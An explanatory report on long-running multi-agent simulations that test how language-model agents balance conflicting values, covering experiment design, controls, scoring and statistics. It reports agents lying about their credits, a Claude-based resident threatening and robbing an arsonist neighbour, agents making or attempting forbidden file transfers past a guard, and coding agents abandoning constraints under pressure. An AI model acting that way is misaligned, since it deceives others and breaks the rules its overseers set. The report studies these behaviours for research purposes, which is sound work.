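# Long-running multi-agent simulations as tests of how AI agents balance conflicting human values

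## What the simulations test and where they came from

Long-running multi-agent simulations are computer worlds in which several AI agents talk, trade, vote and compete for things they need, for hundreds of steps or for days. Researchers use them to study what agents do when human values such as honesty, fairness, survival and private gain conflict. Most of the agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of the experiments date from 2023 or later, although the idea of simulating a small society on a computer is decades old.

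*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) simulates a town with ten residents. Residents constantly lose energy and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each resident starts with three and can earn more by pitching recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. A quicker way to get credits is to rob a nearby resident, which yields everything the victim holds, up to ten credits. The instructions describe theft as illegal and risky, but the software doesn't prevent it.

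If someone asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 once whether it would steal, it would probably answer no. Kade, a resident that ran on this model, committed no offence in 1,826 actions in a version of the town where all ten residents ran on Claude. In another version, where the residents ran on models from four companies, Kade kept to the rules until day 10. By then Flora, a neighbour that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had set fire to Kade's home twice and to the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora and stole from Flora twice, its only offences in 4,122 actions.

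Asking only about theft would also have missed the dishonesty that appeared under scarcity in the all-Claude town. Nobody there stole, punched or burned anything in fifteen days. But Akkil and colleagues checked the residents' pleas for help against the credit ledger and confirmed 18 messages, from a handful of episodes, in which a resident claimed to have no credits while holding some.

The published figures come from one run of each version, and Kade was instructed to take risks that other agents avoid, so the story is weak evidence about Claude. Still, a questionnaire would not have included the ten days or the hostile neighbour that it took to produce those two thefts.

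### The basic terms

In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a memory and a set of actions, so it can keep acting without a person prompting each step. A run is one complete simulation, from the world's starting state to its end. The horizon is the length of a run, measured in steps, simulated days or real time.

In a value conflict, serving one value means sacrificing some of another. Flora's fires put Kade in this position, because respecting the law meant leaving an arsonist unpunished. An agent can respond to such conflicts by maximising one value and neglecting the rest, or it can balance them by keeping every value above an acceptable level over time. The difference matters for scoring, because an agent that died after giving away all its credits would still have a high average generosity over its short life.

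Researchers also have to distinguish an agent's assigned values from its expressed values. Assigned values are those the experimenter gives the agent, usually in its instructions. Expressed values are those an observer, often another language model (a model judge), infers from what the agent says or does. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) separates instantiation, which is whether an agent expresses its assigned values at the start, from retention, which is whether it later still expresses the values it expressed at the start. Value drift is a failure of retention in which an agent's expressed values undergo a lasting change during a run, without new facts or instructions that justify the change.

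Atif and colleagues gave about 1,200 agents value profiles from a real survey and had them argue in pairs about topics such as water limits for farmers. Under strict scoring, fewer than half of the agents expressed their assigned profile in their first two conversations, with each of the three language models tested. Only 1.9% to 6.4% drifted afterwards. A researcher who compared only the assigned profile with the final conversation would have mistaken the initial mismatches for drift. Each agent had only about six conversations on average, so the low drift figure is weak evidence about what happens over weeks.

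### Drift and its look-alikes

An agent that behaves worse on day 10 than on day 1 may have lost track of the world rather than changed its values. *Project Sid* (2024), a report from the company Altera on large societies of agents in the video game Minecraft, describes how this happens. Somebody asks an agent playing a villager what it is eating, and it answers "a bagel", although it is eating nothing. That answer is included in its later prompts, so the agent stops looking for food. In another case, an agent has separate components for conversation and action. When a neighbour asks it for a pickaxe, the conversational component replies "Sure thing!", but the action component sends the agent off exploring. The neighbour sees what looks like a broken promise, and may go on to try mining with a pickaxe it does not have.

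Errors like these spread from agent to agent, so a whole town of agents can seem to have become dishonest when they are only confused. Checking statements against a log helps, but it can't establish whether a false statement was deliberate. In one case that Akkil and colleagues count as deception, an agent's transfer of a credit failed for lack of funds, and two seconds later the agent announced that it had sent the credit. The log shows that the announcement was false, but not whether the agent had noticed the failure, and incompetence seems at least as good an explanation as deception.

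A sensible agent also changes its conduct when its circumstances change. A resident that gives credits away in a good week and stops when it is down to its last one has not necessarily become less generous. Similarly, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that people typically attach more importance to values they can easily attain and less to values that their circumstances block. The exceptions are security and material well-being, which matter more to people in hardship. One way to test whether an agent's change was this kind of justified adaptation is to restore the old conditions. If the agent becomes generous again once it has credits, it was adapting, but if it doesn't, something in the agent or its memory has probably shifted.

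Chance also affects the results. Language models usually pick their words by sampling from a range of likely ones, so the same agent in the same state can act differently on two occasions, and one early difference can make two runs turn out very differently. The only real remedy is to repeat the run. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each condition of their simulated community several times and plotted both the average and the spread between runs, so readers can see whether an effect is larger than the random variation.

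By these standards, Kade's thefts are a poor example of value drift. The change did not last, since Kade committed no further offences. It also followed a new fact, the fires, though people will disagree about whether arson justifies robbing the arsonist. And three acts out of more than four thousand are so few that chance could have played a part. Peer influence, a change in an agent's behaviour caused by the agents around it, describes the episode better. Akkil and colleagues call it "normative drift", a slightly misleading name because the change may disappear when the surrounding agents are gone.

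### Two schemes for naming values

Researchers need a list of values to report which one prevailed, and two lists from social science recur in the simulations. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide a person's choices, and he arranges ten of them in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and the further apart two values are, the more often acting on one works against the other. The values fall into groups that form two oppositions, and hedonism (pleasure for oneself) belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

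| Group | Values and their goals | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power (status, control over people and resources); achievement (personal success by social standards) | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
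| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Openness to change |

The easiest conflict to picture in a simulated town is between achievement and benevolence. An agent can spend the day perfecting its grant pitch, or it can help a neighbour whose energy is running out. Schwartz (2022) calls some other conflicts, such as power against universalism, near-universal among people. But the evidence for Schwartz's circle of values comes from human respondents in 67 nations, so a language model's tendencies may not fall into the same pattern. Schwartz, Vecchione, Davidov and colleagues later refined the same continuum into 19 values, but the original ten remain the usual choice. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, strengthen or weaken one of the ten at a time and observe how the community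 changes.

The other, coarser scheme is the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which places whole societies on two axes, based on polls dating back to the early 1980s. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures the role of religious doctrine. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives, and societies near the survival end also put more emphasis on economic and physical security. Atif and colleagues scored each of their agents high, medium or low on both axes, based on a real respondent's answers to ten survey questions.

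One of their discussion topics, financial independence for homemakers, shows how the second axis can produce a conflict. An agent near the survival end would tend to put household security and duties to relatives first, while one near the self-expression end would favour a woman's freedom to run her own life, even at some risk to that security. An agent in the middle has to find some way to honour both. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew these axes to summarise differences between countries, and later researchers have questioned whether the data support two axes rather than one. A position on the map therefore describes any single person's outlook only roughly. The map's advantage is that researchers can check a simulated population against a real one.

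### Why time and company matter

Time matters first because agents remember. The residents in Akkil and colleagues' town keep a record of events, write diaries and label their relationships. Much of this is included in their instructions on later turns, so a grudge from day 4 can still be there on day 10. Atif and colleagues likewise had each agent carry forward a summary of every past conversation, including an estimate of how it had affected the agent's values. Survey-style tests leave out this history because the model states its values in isolation and never has to defend them against anyone.

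Small choices also compound. A resident that spends slightly more than it earns looks fine for several days and then has to choose between begging, stealing and dying. A one-hour test would end before that happened. Akkil and colleagues report that small first-day differences in which tools the agents picked and how they talked had grown into quite different patterns of behaviour by the second week.

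Most of the pressure on an agent comes from other agents. They create scarcity, as in the community that Zhang and colleagues built, where each factory splits its output evenly among its workers and each new worker reduces everyone else's share. Agents can also imitate one another, retaliate when harmed, and bargain over votes and credits. None of this happens when a researcher tests a model alone, and a model that behaves well in that setting may or may not behave well in a group.

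The drawback is that causes become hard to trace. With ten agents, dozens of locations and live news from outside, almost anything could have changed a given decision, and Akkil and colleagues present their observations as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. This is the main reason smaller, simpler experiments are still useful.

### Forerunners

Social scientists were simulating societies long before language models existed. In agent-based models, such as those Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, simple programs follow fixed rules for gathering resources and dealing with their neighbours, and the modeller observes the collective result. Such a model can show what a given set of motives leads to, but not whether an agent will stick to its motives, because the modeller wrote them into the rules.

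Machine-learning researchers replaced the fixed rules with learning. In the sequential social dilemmas that Joel Leibo and colleagues published in 2017, and in their Melting Pot test suite of 2021, neural networks learn by trial and error to play games in which private gain and the common good can conflict. These agents could behave in ways the researchers did not expect. But they chose from a small set of moves and could not talk freely, so they could not plead, promise or appeal to a rule, and their only objective was a higher score.

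Smallville, a small-town world in the style of the game The Sims, introduced language to these simulations. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wrote a one-paragraph identity for each of its 25 residents and ran them on the model behind ChatGPT. Each resident has a memory stream, a plain-English record of everything it experiences. At each moment the software retrieves the memories that score highest on relevance, recency and importance. Each resident periodically condenses its memories into broader conclusions (reflection) and turns these into a schedule for the day (planning), and both are added to the stream. In the best-known episode, the researchers told one resident that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the residents passed on the invitation, asked each other out, and turned up together at the right time.

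Park and colleagues wanted believable characters, so they interviewed the agents to see whether they stayed in character. They found that removing memory, reflection or planning made the agents less convincing. Nothing in the town forced a resident to choose between being kind and staying alive. One common error was that residents spoke too formally, a habit they picked up from the underlying model. Atif and colleagues later found that the model's values also carried over into the characters it was assigned.

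*Project Sid* scaled the idea up to societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents, which took on specialised jobs, followed and amended collective rules, and spread a religion. In one small experiment, a chef had a limited supply of food and four hungry characters to feed, some friendly and some hostile. The chef gave the food mostly to those he believed valued him. Altera's researchers counted this as a success because the agent had inferred the others' feelings and acted on them. Somebody studying fairness would call it favouritism, since the hostile characters were hungry too.

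In 2024, researchers began deliberately building the conflict into their simulations. In GovSim, language-model agents managed a shared resource that they could use up. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues had made the agents' values the experimental variable, and Akkil and colleagues had put models from competing companies in one simulated town for two weeks.

This report begins with the methods for building and scoring a lasting conflict, because every result depends on them. It then presents the evidence in order from the most controlled settings to the least: small tasks with competing objectives, shared resources and markets, communities of agents with assigned human values, open towns that run for days or weeks, and agents at work in real settings. The real settings make it possible to examine how far the simulated results carry over.

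## How to build a lasting value conflict and score it

A simulation tests balance only if the agent has to keep resolving the conflict between two values. Suppose an agent divides a daily budget between its own reserves and a neighbour in need. If an even split always keeps both of them alive, the agent has nothing left to decide once it finds that split, and the remaining days only test whether it can repeat it. If its income and the neighbour's needs vary, no fixed split works, and the agent has to weigh its reserves against those needs every day. An easy way to check a design is to run scripted agents with simple rules ("always half", "never give") first. If any of them does acceptably on both values, a fixed rule can resolve the conflict, and the simulation doesn't test balance.

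### The conflict and the pressure behind it

Some published designs would fail this check. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) studies a planning agent that holds a restricted file and chooses who should work on it. Using an outside specialist earns 10 points, but the rules forbid sending the file outside without approval. Keeping the work inside earns 10 points at first, then 8, 5 and 2 as the pressure rises. Raising the pressure in steps is a good idea because chance is unlikely to produce an effect that grows with each step. Forbidden transfers rose from 0% to 20.8% among agents whose instructions left the rule out. But agents can also request approval, which makes the transfer legitimate and earns 9 points, so an agent that always asks gives up only one point at every pressure level. The experiment can therefore show whether agents find the permitted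 route, but not how much they would give up to follow the rules.

An instruction can also settle a conflict. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave single coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a written constraint, such as an instruction to export user records without anonymising them. Comments in the code argued for the opposing value, in this case privacy. Each task forces a yes-or-no choice that the constraint has already decided, so the experiment measures whether agents obey under pressure more than how they balance the two values.

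Its strength is that it runs every pair of values in both directions. When the constraint favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini was violating it in every run by the ninth task, but the model rarely violated the constraint when the priority was reversed. This suggests that the model gives security more weight than efficiency. The efficiency version alone might have given the impression that the model forgets its instructions in long sessions.

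The format of an agent's value instructions can affect its behaviour as much as the values themselves. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. All the agents had the same payoff-maximising persona, written either as plain prose or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the bulleted version lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the format changed the rate by about one point. A researcher who assigned fairness in prose and profit in bullets could therefore mistake a large effect of the formatting for an effect of the values, so it seems wise to write each value in several formats and spread them across the runs.

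Once the values are in place, the simulation needs a way to keep renewing the pressure on agents. Scarcity does this automatically when energy drains every hour, but agents can settle into a routine if the drain never changes. A shock breaks the routine, and because researchers choose its date, they can cleanly compare the agents' behavior before and after. Akkil and colleagues' platform can simulate sudden shortages, broken infrastructure and phishing attacks.

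Other agents are the most natural source of pressure and the hardest to control. The pressure depends on what they happen to do, so it can vary greatly between two runs of the same design. Kade, for example, had an arsonist as a neighbour, which nobody had planned. Scripted peers are less realistic but apply the same pressure in every run. Ye and colleagues used them in part of their study, where a single agent played against opponents with a fixed policy.

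### Consequences, actions and memory

Irreversible consequences raise the stakes, but they also remove agents from the data. In Akkil and colleagues' town, an agent can die from a lack of energy or by a 70% vote. They measure inequality at the end of a run only among the survivors, who were three of the ten agents in the town with mixed models. An average over survivors can improve because the neediest agents have died. One remedy is to keep dead agents in the sample and score their survival as zero on every remaining day.

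The list of available actions limits what an agent can express. If agents in a simulated town have no way to steal, the simulation can't test whether they resist the temptation. Including an action called "arson" may encourage agents to set fires, though this is disputed, as discussed with the open towns. Actions can also be too coarse. If an agent can give away only everything or nothing, even a well-balanced agent looks extreme on any single day.

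It also helps to log what agents attempt as well as what they complete. Abdullah X compared a detailed written rule with a software guard that checks each transfer against the file's original permissions. Both resulted in no completed forbidden transfers in 384 episodes. Agents never attempted one under the written rule, but they did in 51 episodes under the guard. A log of only completed actions would have missed this difference. The guard also returned control to the agent after each block, which made it possible to see what the agent did next. In 44 of the 51 episodes, the agent went on to finish the job legitimately.

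Memory determines which changes in an agent can last. The language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so anything an agent learns is stored either in the text that the software saves and feeds back to it or in the state of the world. If an agent sees only its last ten events, it can't resent another agent for something that happened earlier. An agent that rereads its own summaries may come to treat a passing remark as a principle.

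There is little evidence on how much this matters. Ye and colleagues varied how they presented the game's history to Prisoner's Dilemma players, and how far back agents on a simulated social network could see, and found small effects or none. But the games lasted ten rounds, and the researchers held the network agents' opinions fixed, so grudges had little chance to develop in either test.

A run has to last long enough for the pressure to affect the agents' behaviour. According to a model judge, GPT-5 mini never deliberately violated the constraint on the first of Saebo and colleagues' tasks but violated it every time by the ninth, so a one-task test would have missed the problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that some behaviour emerges only when agents start adapting to each other's strategies. On a fixed budget, however, doubling the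 length of each run halves the number of runs a researcher can afford.

The last choice is whether the agents share one model. Ten copies of a model are likely to make similar mistakes at similar moments, and a town of copies may lack the variety that produces the behaviour of interest. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that simulated agents should be about as varied as the human population under study. That standard makes sense for simulations of people, but a town of copies is the realistic case for a company that plans to deploy a thousand copies of one model. Mixing models adds variety, but agents then differ in model as well as in role and circumstances, which makes it harder to tell why they behave differently.

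### Controls

The most important control is the same world without the conflict. If behaviour changes in both worlds, perhaps because the agents' transcripts keep growing, the conflict did not cause the change. Saebo and colleagues ran every constraint without the hostile comments. One constraint told agents to write passwords directly into the code, a convenient but insecure practice. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to follow it even when no comment argued against it. A model judge that looked for explicitly planned violations did not confirm these, so the researchers suspect that the models were simply failing at the instruction. Without the control, those failures would have looked like drift towards security.

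The control world should remove the value conflict and change as little else as possible. Making energy free would remove the conflict between generosity and survival, but it would also change the agents' daily lives, because they would no longer spend hours working to pay for it. A closer match would keep the work but pay for energy from a separate fund, so that agents could be generous without giving up anything they need.

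A second control runs the same agents without peers. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of a Qwen3 model private briefs on how to divide a community grant and had them talk in pairs for thirty rounds. Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the grant. The drift score, the sum of the absolute changes on five traits, averaged 1.68 for the copies that talked and 0.76 for copies given the same briefs but no conversation.

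About three-quarters of the increase also appeared in copies that worked alone, which scored 1.45. These copies received the same briefs and made as many calls to the model as the agents that talked to each other, but wrote only to themselves. Chance could explain the rest of the increase (p = 0.14, and 0.39 in a second scenario about a workplace budget), so the paper's title claims more than this comparison supports. Solitary agents in a control need to be as busy as the social ones, because otherwise the effect of company can't be separated from the effect of a long history.

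Resetting memory separates changes in the agent from changes in its circumstances. The researcher makes two copies of a run's complete state near its end, erases the agents' memories in one, and lets both continue. If the agents without memories go back to their original behavior, the change was in the memories. If the agents in both copies keep behaving as they did just before the split, their circumstances are probably driving the change. Zheng and colleagues tried a milder test, replacing the agents' structured memory with verbatim excerpts of past conversations. The drift remained, though they had only three runs per condition.

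Finally, researchers can swap models between roles. Kade, whose assigned role was "risk researcher", committed offences in 0.07% of actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in an all-Grok town. This suggests that the model matters more than the role, but Kade's neighbours changed as well. A proper swap would exchange the roles of two models in the same town and rerun the simulation.

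It is also worth checking that every role makes decisions. Abdullah X tried eight assignments of models to three roles over 576 episodes, but only the planner chose actions, because the software completed each task as soon as the planner delegated it. He acknowledges that the results therefore show how much the choice of planner matters, but not how different models interact.

### From behaviour to a score

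Actions are better evidence than statements, and simple code can often count them. Saebo and colleagues searched the agents' code for fixed patterns, such as whether a setting called "anonymize" was on or off, and found this more reliable than asking a model judge (the section on open towns describes an audit of such a judge). Statements are still worth recording, because an agent that praises fairness while its gifts shrink has a different problem from one that has openly given up on fairness.

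A drift score compares behaviour in an early and a late window. Researchers should fix both windows before they look at the data, because they might otherwise choose an unusually generous day as the baseline, which would make any return to normal look like a decline. Atif and colleagues used each agent's first two conversations as its baseline. In a simulated town, the first day may be a poor baseline because agents are still learning what their actions do, but a later one could miss changes that the pressure has already caused.

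The population average can misrepresent how individual agents change. If half the agents become more generous and half become less generous by the same amount, the average doesn't change. If the generous agents die, the average falls even though no agent has changed. Averaging absolute changes stops them from cancelling out, but it counts noise as drift. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, copies with no brief and no conversation still changed their answers by about 1.2 points on the grant scenario, just from taking the questionnaire twice. It is safest to report the average change with its sign, the spread between agents, and the same figures for the control.

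Combining several values into one score is harder. A weighted sum lets a high score on one value make up for the neglect of another. A minimum counts only the worst-served value. Concave functions, such as the square root, fall between the two because each further unit of a value adds less than the one before. The table applies all three to two invented agents, with equal weights and both values on a scale from 0 to 1.

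| Invented agent | Honesty | Survival | Weighted sum | Average of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum ranks the lopsided agent higher, and the other two scores reverse the order. This can happen with real data. Abdullah X calculated a composite score that starts from the value of the completed task and subtracts a few hundredths of a point for each event such as a blocked action or a request for approval, but nothing for breaking the rule. Agents without any rule had the highest average of the six conditions, 7.51, although they made forbidden transfers in 12% of episodes. Agents with the detailed written rule made no forbidden transfers and had the lowest average, 6.24. Abdullah X plays this score down because he chose the weights himself, and relies instead on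 the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation.

A minimum has weaknesses of its own. It ignores every value but the worst, so one badly measured value can determine the whole result, and it assumes that 0.5 on honesty is in some sense as good as 0.5 on survival. A concave function is less brittle, although it also needs comparable scales. (BioBlue, a set of small balancing tasks in the next section, builds diminishing returns into the reward itself.)

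The score also depends on whether you average over time before or after taking the minimum across values. Suppose an agent scores 1 on honesty and 0 on survival every day for one week, then the reverse the next. Averaging each value over the two weeks and then taking the minimum gives 0.5, but taking the minimum each day and then averaging gives 0. Taking the daily minimum is right for values that must be met every day, such as staying alive, but too strict for generosity, which most people would accept in alternate weeks.

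### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten agents live in a town for fifteen days and divide their budgets between helping neighbours (value A) and their own reserves. In the conflict world there is too little for both. In the control world a separate fund pays for energy. Between the early and the late window, the average share for value A falls from 0.50 to 0.35 in the conflict world and from 0.49 to 0.46 in the control. The drift due to the conflict is the difference between the two changes:

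(0.35 − 0.50) − (0.46 − 0.49) = −0.15 + 0.03 = −0.12

So the conflict seems to have cost value A twelve percentage points of the budget. Whether to believe this depends on how much the change varies from run to run. Say the researcher ran each world five times, and the change had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs in both arms. The standard error of the drift is then

√(0.08²/5 + 0.08²/5) ≈ 0.05

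The drift is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, barely above the 2.3 that a conventional t-test requires with five runs per arm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to just below zero, so the conflict may have moved anywhere from almost none to about a quarter of the budget away from value A.

With one run per arm, the drift is still −0.12, but the researcher can't tell whether that is large, because estimating the standard deviation takes repeated runs. If the true standard deviation were 0.08, two runs of the same world would have more than a one-in-four chance of differing by at least 0.12.

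Five runs per arm is also a small sample. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a paper on automated code editing, gives a formula for the smallest true effect that a design detects 80% of the time. Adapted to two arms, the formula gives about 0.16 for five runs per arm and 0.12 for eight. If the true drift is −0.12, the five-run experiment will miss it almost half the time.

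### Why ten agents are not ten observations

With ten agents in each of five runs, it is tempting to claim fifty observations per arm. But agents in the same run share a history. One fire or one clever speech can change all ten of them, and the next run may have no fire. Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between runs rather than between agents within a run. The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out its cost in 1965. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, clustering inflates the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of observations per cluster. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents carry the information of

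10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent agents. Adding agents hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, even with a thousand residents.

A correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between −0.08 and 0.13 for their questionnaire. In that range, eight agents provide at least as much information as four independent ones. The correlation is presumably much higher in a town where everybody depends on the same food or neighbours. All ten agents in Akkil and colleagues' all-Grok town died within four days, and it would be unreasonable to count those deaths as ten independent observations of Grok.

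The right unit of analysis is the world, not the agent, even if the correlation is low, because the researcher assigns the conflict to a whole world at once. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the principle that researchers should cluster data according to how they sampled and assigned treatments, whatever the correlation. Zheng and colleagues accordingly treat each interacting population as one observation.

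Most published guidance covers sets of test questions rather than societies of agents, but the same logic applies to both. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the best-known source, recommends standard errors that treat related answers as a cluster. These standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements these methods.

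The usual corrections need more clusters than most budgets allow. *GYROval* gives about fifty as the standard minimum, which here means fifty towns, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise advises against the standard confidence intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points.

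When there are only a few runs, the simplest sound method is to reduce each run to one number and compare those numbers between conditions. Zheng and colleagues use an exact permutation test, which lists every way of dividing the runs between the two conditions and counts how many produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With too few runs, this test can't produce a low p-value. Three runs per condition can be divided in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. Five per condition can be divided in 252 ways, which lowers the minimum to 0.008.

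Researchers whose simulations take little compute can repeat them many more times. Ye and colleagues ran each condition thirty times. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) also used thirty runs. It simulated thirty days of a technology forum and compared the runs with thirty matching periods from Voat, a real forum. Akkil and colleagues repeated each of their towns several times too, but they published only one run of each, so readers can't calculate the spread.

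When runs are expensive, it may be better to shrink the town than to skip repeat runs. If the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.5, one run with ten agents gives about as much information as 1.8 independent agents. Two runs with five agents each together give about as much as 3.3, for a similar number of model calls. But a town of five may be too small for the factions, markets and majorities that the simulation was meant to study.

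## Small controlled tasks with competing objectives

Because small tasks involve no other agents, they can show how time alone affects an agent's behaviour. They also give a baseline for the larger simulations. If an agent working alone can't keep two numbers in balance for a hundred steps, its failure to balance generosity and survival in a simulated town may not need a social explanation.

### Keeping two numbers in balance

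Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) reduced the problem to a very simple form in *BioBlue*. An agent reads a few lines of text describing the current state, replies with one or two whole numbers, and then learns its reward and the new state. It has no map to navigate and nobody to talk to. They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, running each of four tasks ten times per model for 100 steps each time.

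The tasks use two main kinds of reward. One is a target range, which imitates homeostasis, the way a body regulates its temperature or hunger. The agent has an internal level that should stay near 100, and it loses reward only when the level goes above or below a narrow band. The other kind has no upper limit but gives diminishing returns, like the concave scores in the previous section. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas prefers both to a plain sum because eating twice the normal amount doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

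In the diminishing-returns task, the agent divides up to ten units per step between two objectives, A and B. The reward is a logarithm to base 1.01, so raising either total by 1% earns one point. Suppose both totals stand at 120. Ten steps of five units each take both to 170, while ten steps of ten units on A alone take A to 220 and leave B at 120:

Even split: 2 × ln(170/120) / ln(1.01) ≈ 70.0

Everything on A: ln(220/120) / ln(1.01) ≈ 60.9

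The lopsided agent earns about nine points less and also incurs an imbalance penalty, which adds up to 265 over the ten steps as the gap between the totals widens from 10 to 100. The basic instructions explain the diminishing returns, but the agent must work out the implications itself. A second version adds a hint that balancing the totals is beneficial.

Without the hint, both models tended to put all their units into one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with totals of 110 for A and 120 for B, and at first chose sensible splits such as 4 and 6 or 5 and 5. It then shifted toward A one unit at a time, from 6 and 4 to 9 and 1, and from step 11 it put all ten units on A every time. It finished with totals of 1,076 for A and 154 for B. By then, another ten units on A earned 0.9 points, while ten units on B would have earned 6.3. Its log reward for the whole run works out to about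 254, compared with 337 for an agent that split its units evenly throughout.

The hint helped but didn't prevent the failure. In one run with the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 and finished at 659 and 571, an imbalance that lowered its log reward by only about half a point. In another, GPT-4o mini began at 5–5, gave A one unit less at each step, and gave it nothing from the sixth step onwards.

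The strangest results come from a task in which the agent eats to keep two levels, A and B, within their target ranges. Food is unlimited, the levels are independent, and random fluctuations push them up or down. If a level is too high, the agent only has to stop eating for it and wait. In one run, GPT-4o mini did this well for about forty steps, then began eating for B when B was already above its target, and B finished 227 units over. In another run, its portions for B grew by five at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 near the end. B finished almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. In the published excerpts from that run, A stayed within ten units of its target, so the model was still regulating A.

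Serving A takes nothing away from B, so strictly speaking this task contains no value conflict. This makes the failure more worrying in one respect, because the agent had nothing to gain from it on either objective.

The other two tasks went better. When they had a single level to regulate, both models mostly kept it near the target. In the sustainability task, potatoes regrow in proportion to how many the agent leaves in the ground, and the instructions ask for a steady harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested more than was good for long-term yields but never took every potato. GPT-4o mini let the potatoes reach their maximum of 20, then repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4 in turn. The stock returned to 20 even after a harvest of four, so the model could have taken four every time and had a larger and steadier harvest.

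Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrate these failures with excerpts but give no failure rates. Their annotated data contain only failed runs, and one of GPT-4o mini's excerpts from the task with two target ranges comes from the ninth sheet, so apparently at least nine of its ten runs on that task failed in some way, if only mildly. Pihlakas has good reasons for not averaging the runs, which start to fail at different steps and shift towards different objectives, but the failed runs can still be counted. Without a count, it's hard to tell how much the hint helped.

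### Why the agents tip over

The excerpts best fit the explanation that GPT-4o mini was simply continuing number sequences: portions of 15, 20, 25 and 30, and harvests of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and after a few dozen steps much of the text the agent is given consists of its own earlier replies. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this self-imitation. A small accidental trend in those replies could then reinforce itself, which would explain why the failures often follow a period of competent play. It would also explain why agents rarely recover once they start to fail, as Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

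Their other hypotheses fit the results less well. One is that models fall back on maximising when they are unsure, a habit they might have picked up from reinforcement learning, in which more reward is always better. That habit should also have appeared in the task with a single target range, but both models managed that task. A revised abstract of *BioBlue* leaves open why the failures appear only with several objectives.

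Another hypothesis is that developers combine different goals into a plain sum during training, so models never learn to balance them. But if the goals are weighted equally, every way of dividing ten units earns the same reward, which could explain why an agent stays at ten and zero but not why it got there. The researchers also suggest that long repetition may shift a model's internal state towards something like boredom or stress, but they recorded only actions, so their data can't confirm this or rule it out.

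A more mundane possibility is that the models are weak. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) includes an experiment in which newer models searched for the best values of numerical functions, with 200 successive calls per run. The search stalled in 5 of 60 runs with GPT-5-mini, 1 of 60 with DeepSeek-V4 and 16 of 60 with Qwen3.5, meaning that the model kept proposing valid answers without improving on them. The paper attributes the models' poor results mainly to limited ability at numerical search.

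Similarly, language models that choose biochemical experiments tend to exploit what already works and explore too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) attributes this to a gap in competence rather than a preference. An agent that commits entirely to A may likewise have no preference for A and may just have failed to work out that B now gives better results.

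Poor arithmetic can't be the full explanation, though, because an agent needs hardly any to stop eating when a level is 200 units too high. Model weakness is also compatible with self-imitation as an explanation, since a stronger model may be better at noticing that its habit no longer suits the situation. Deleting the agent's history would be a useful test. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that these tasks don't strictly require the history, and that they included it mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use it. If agents without a history stayed balanced, the history would be the likely cause of the imbalance.

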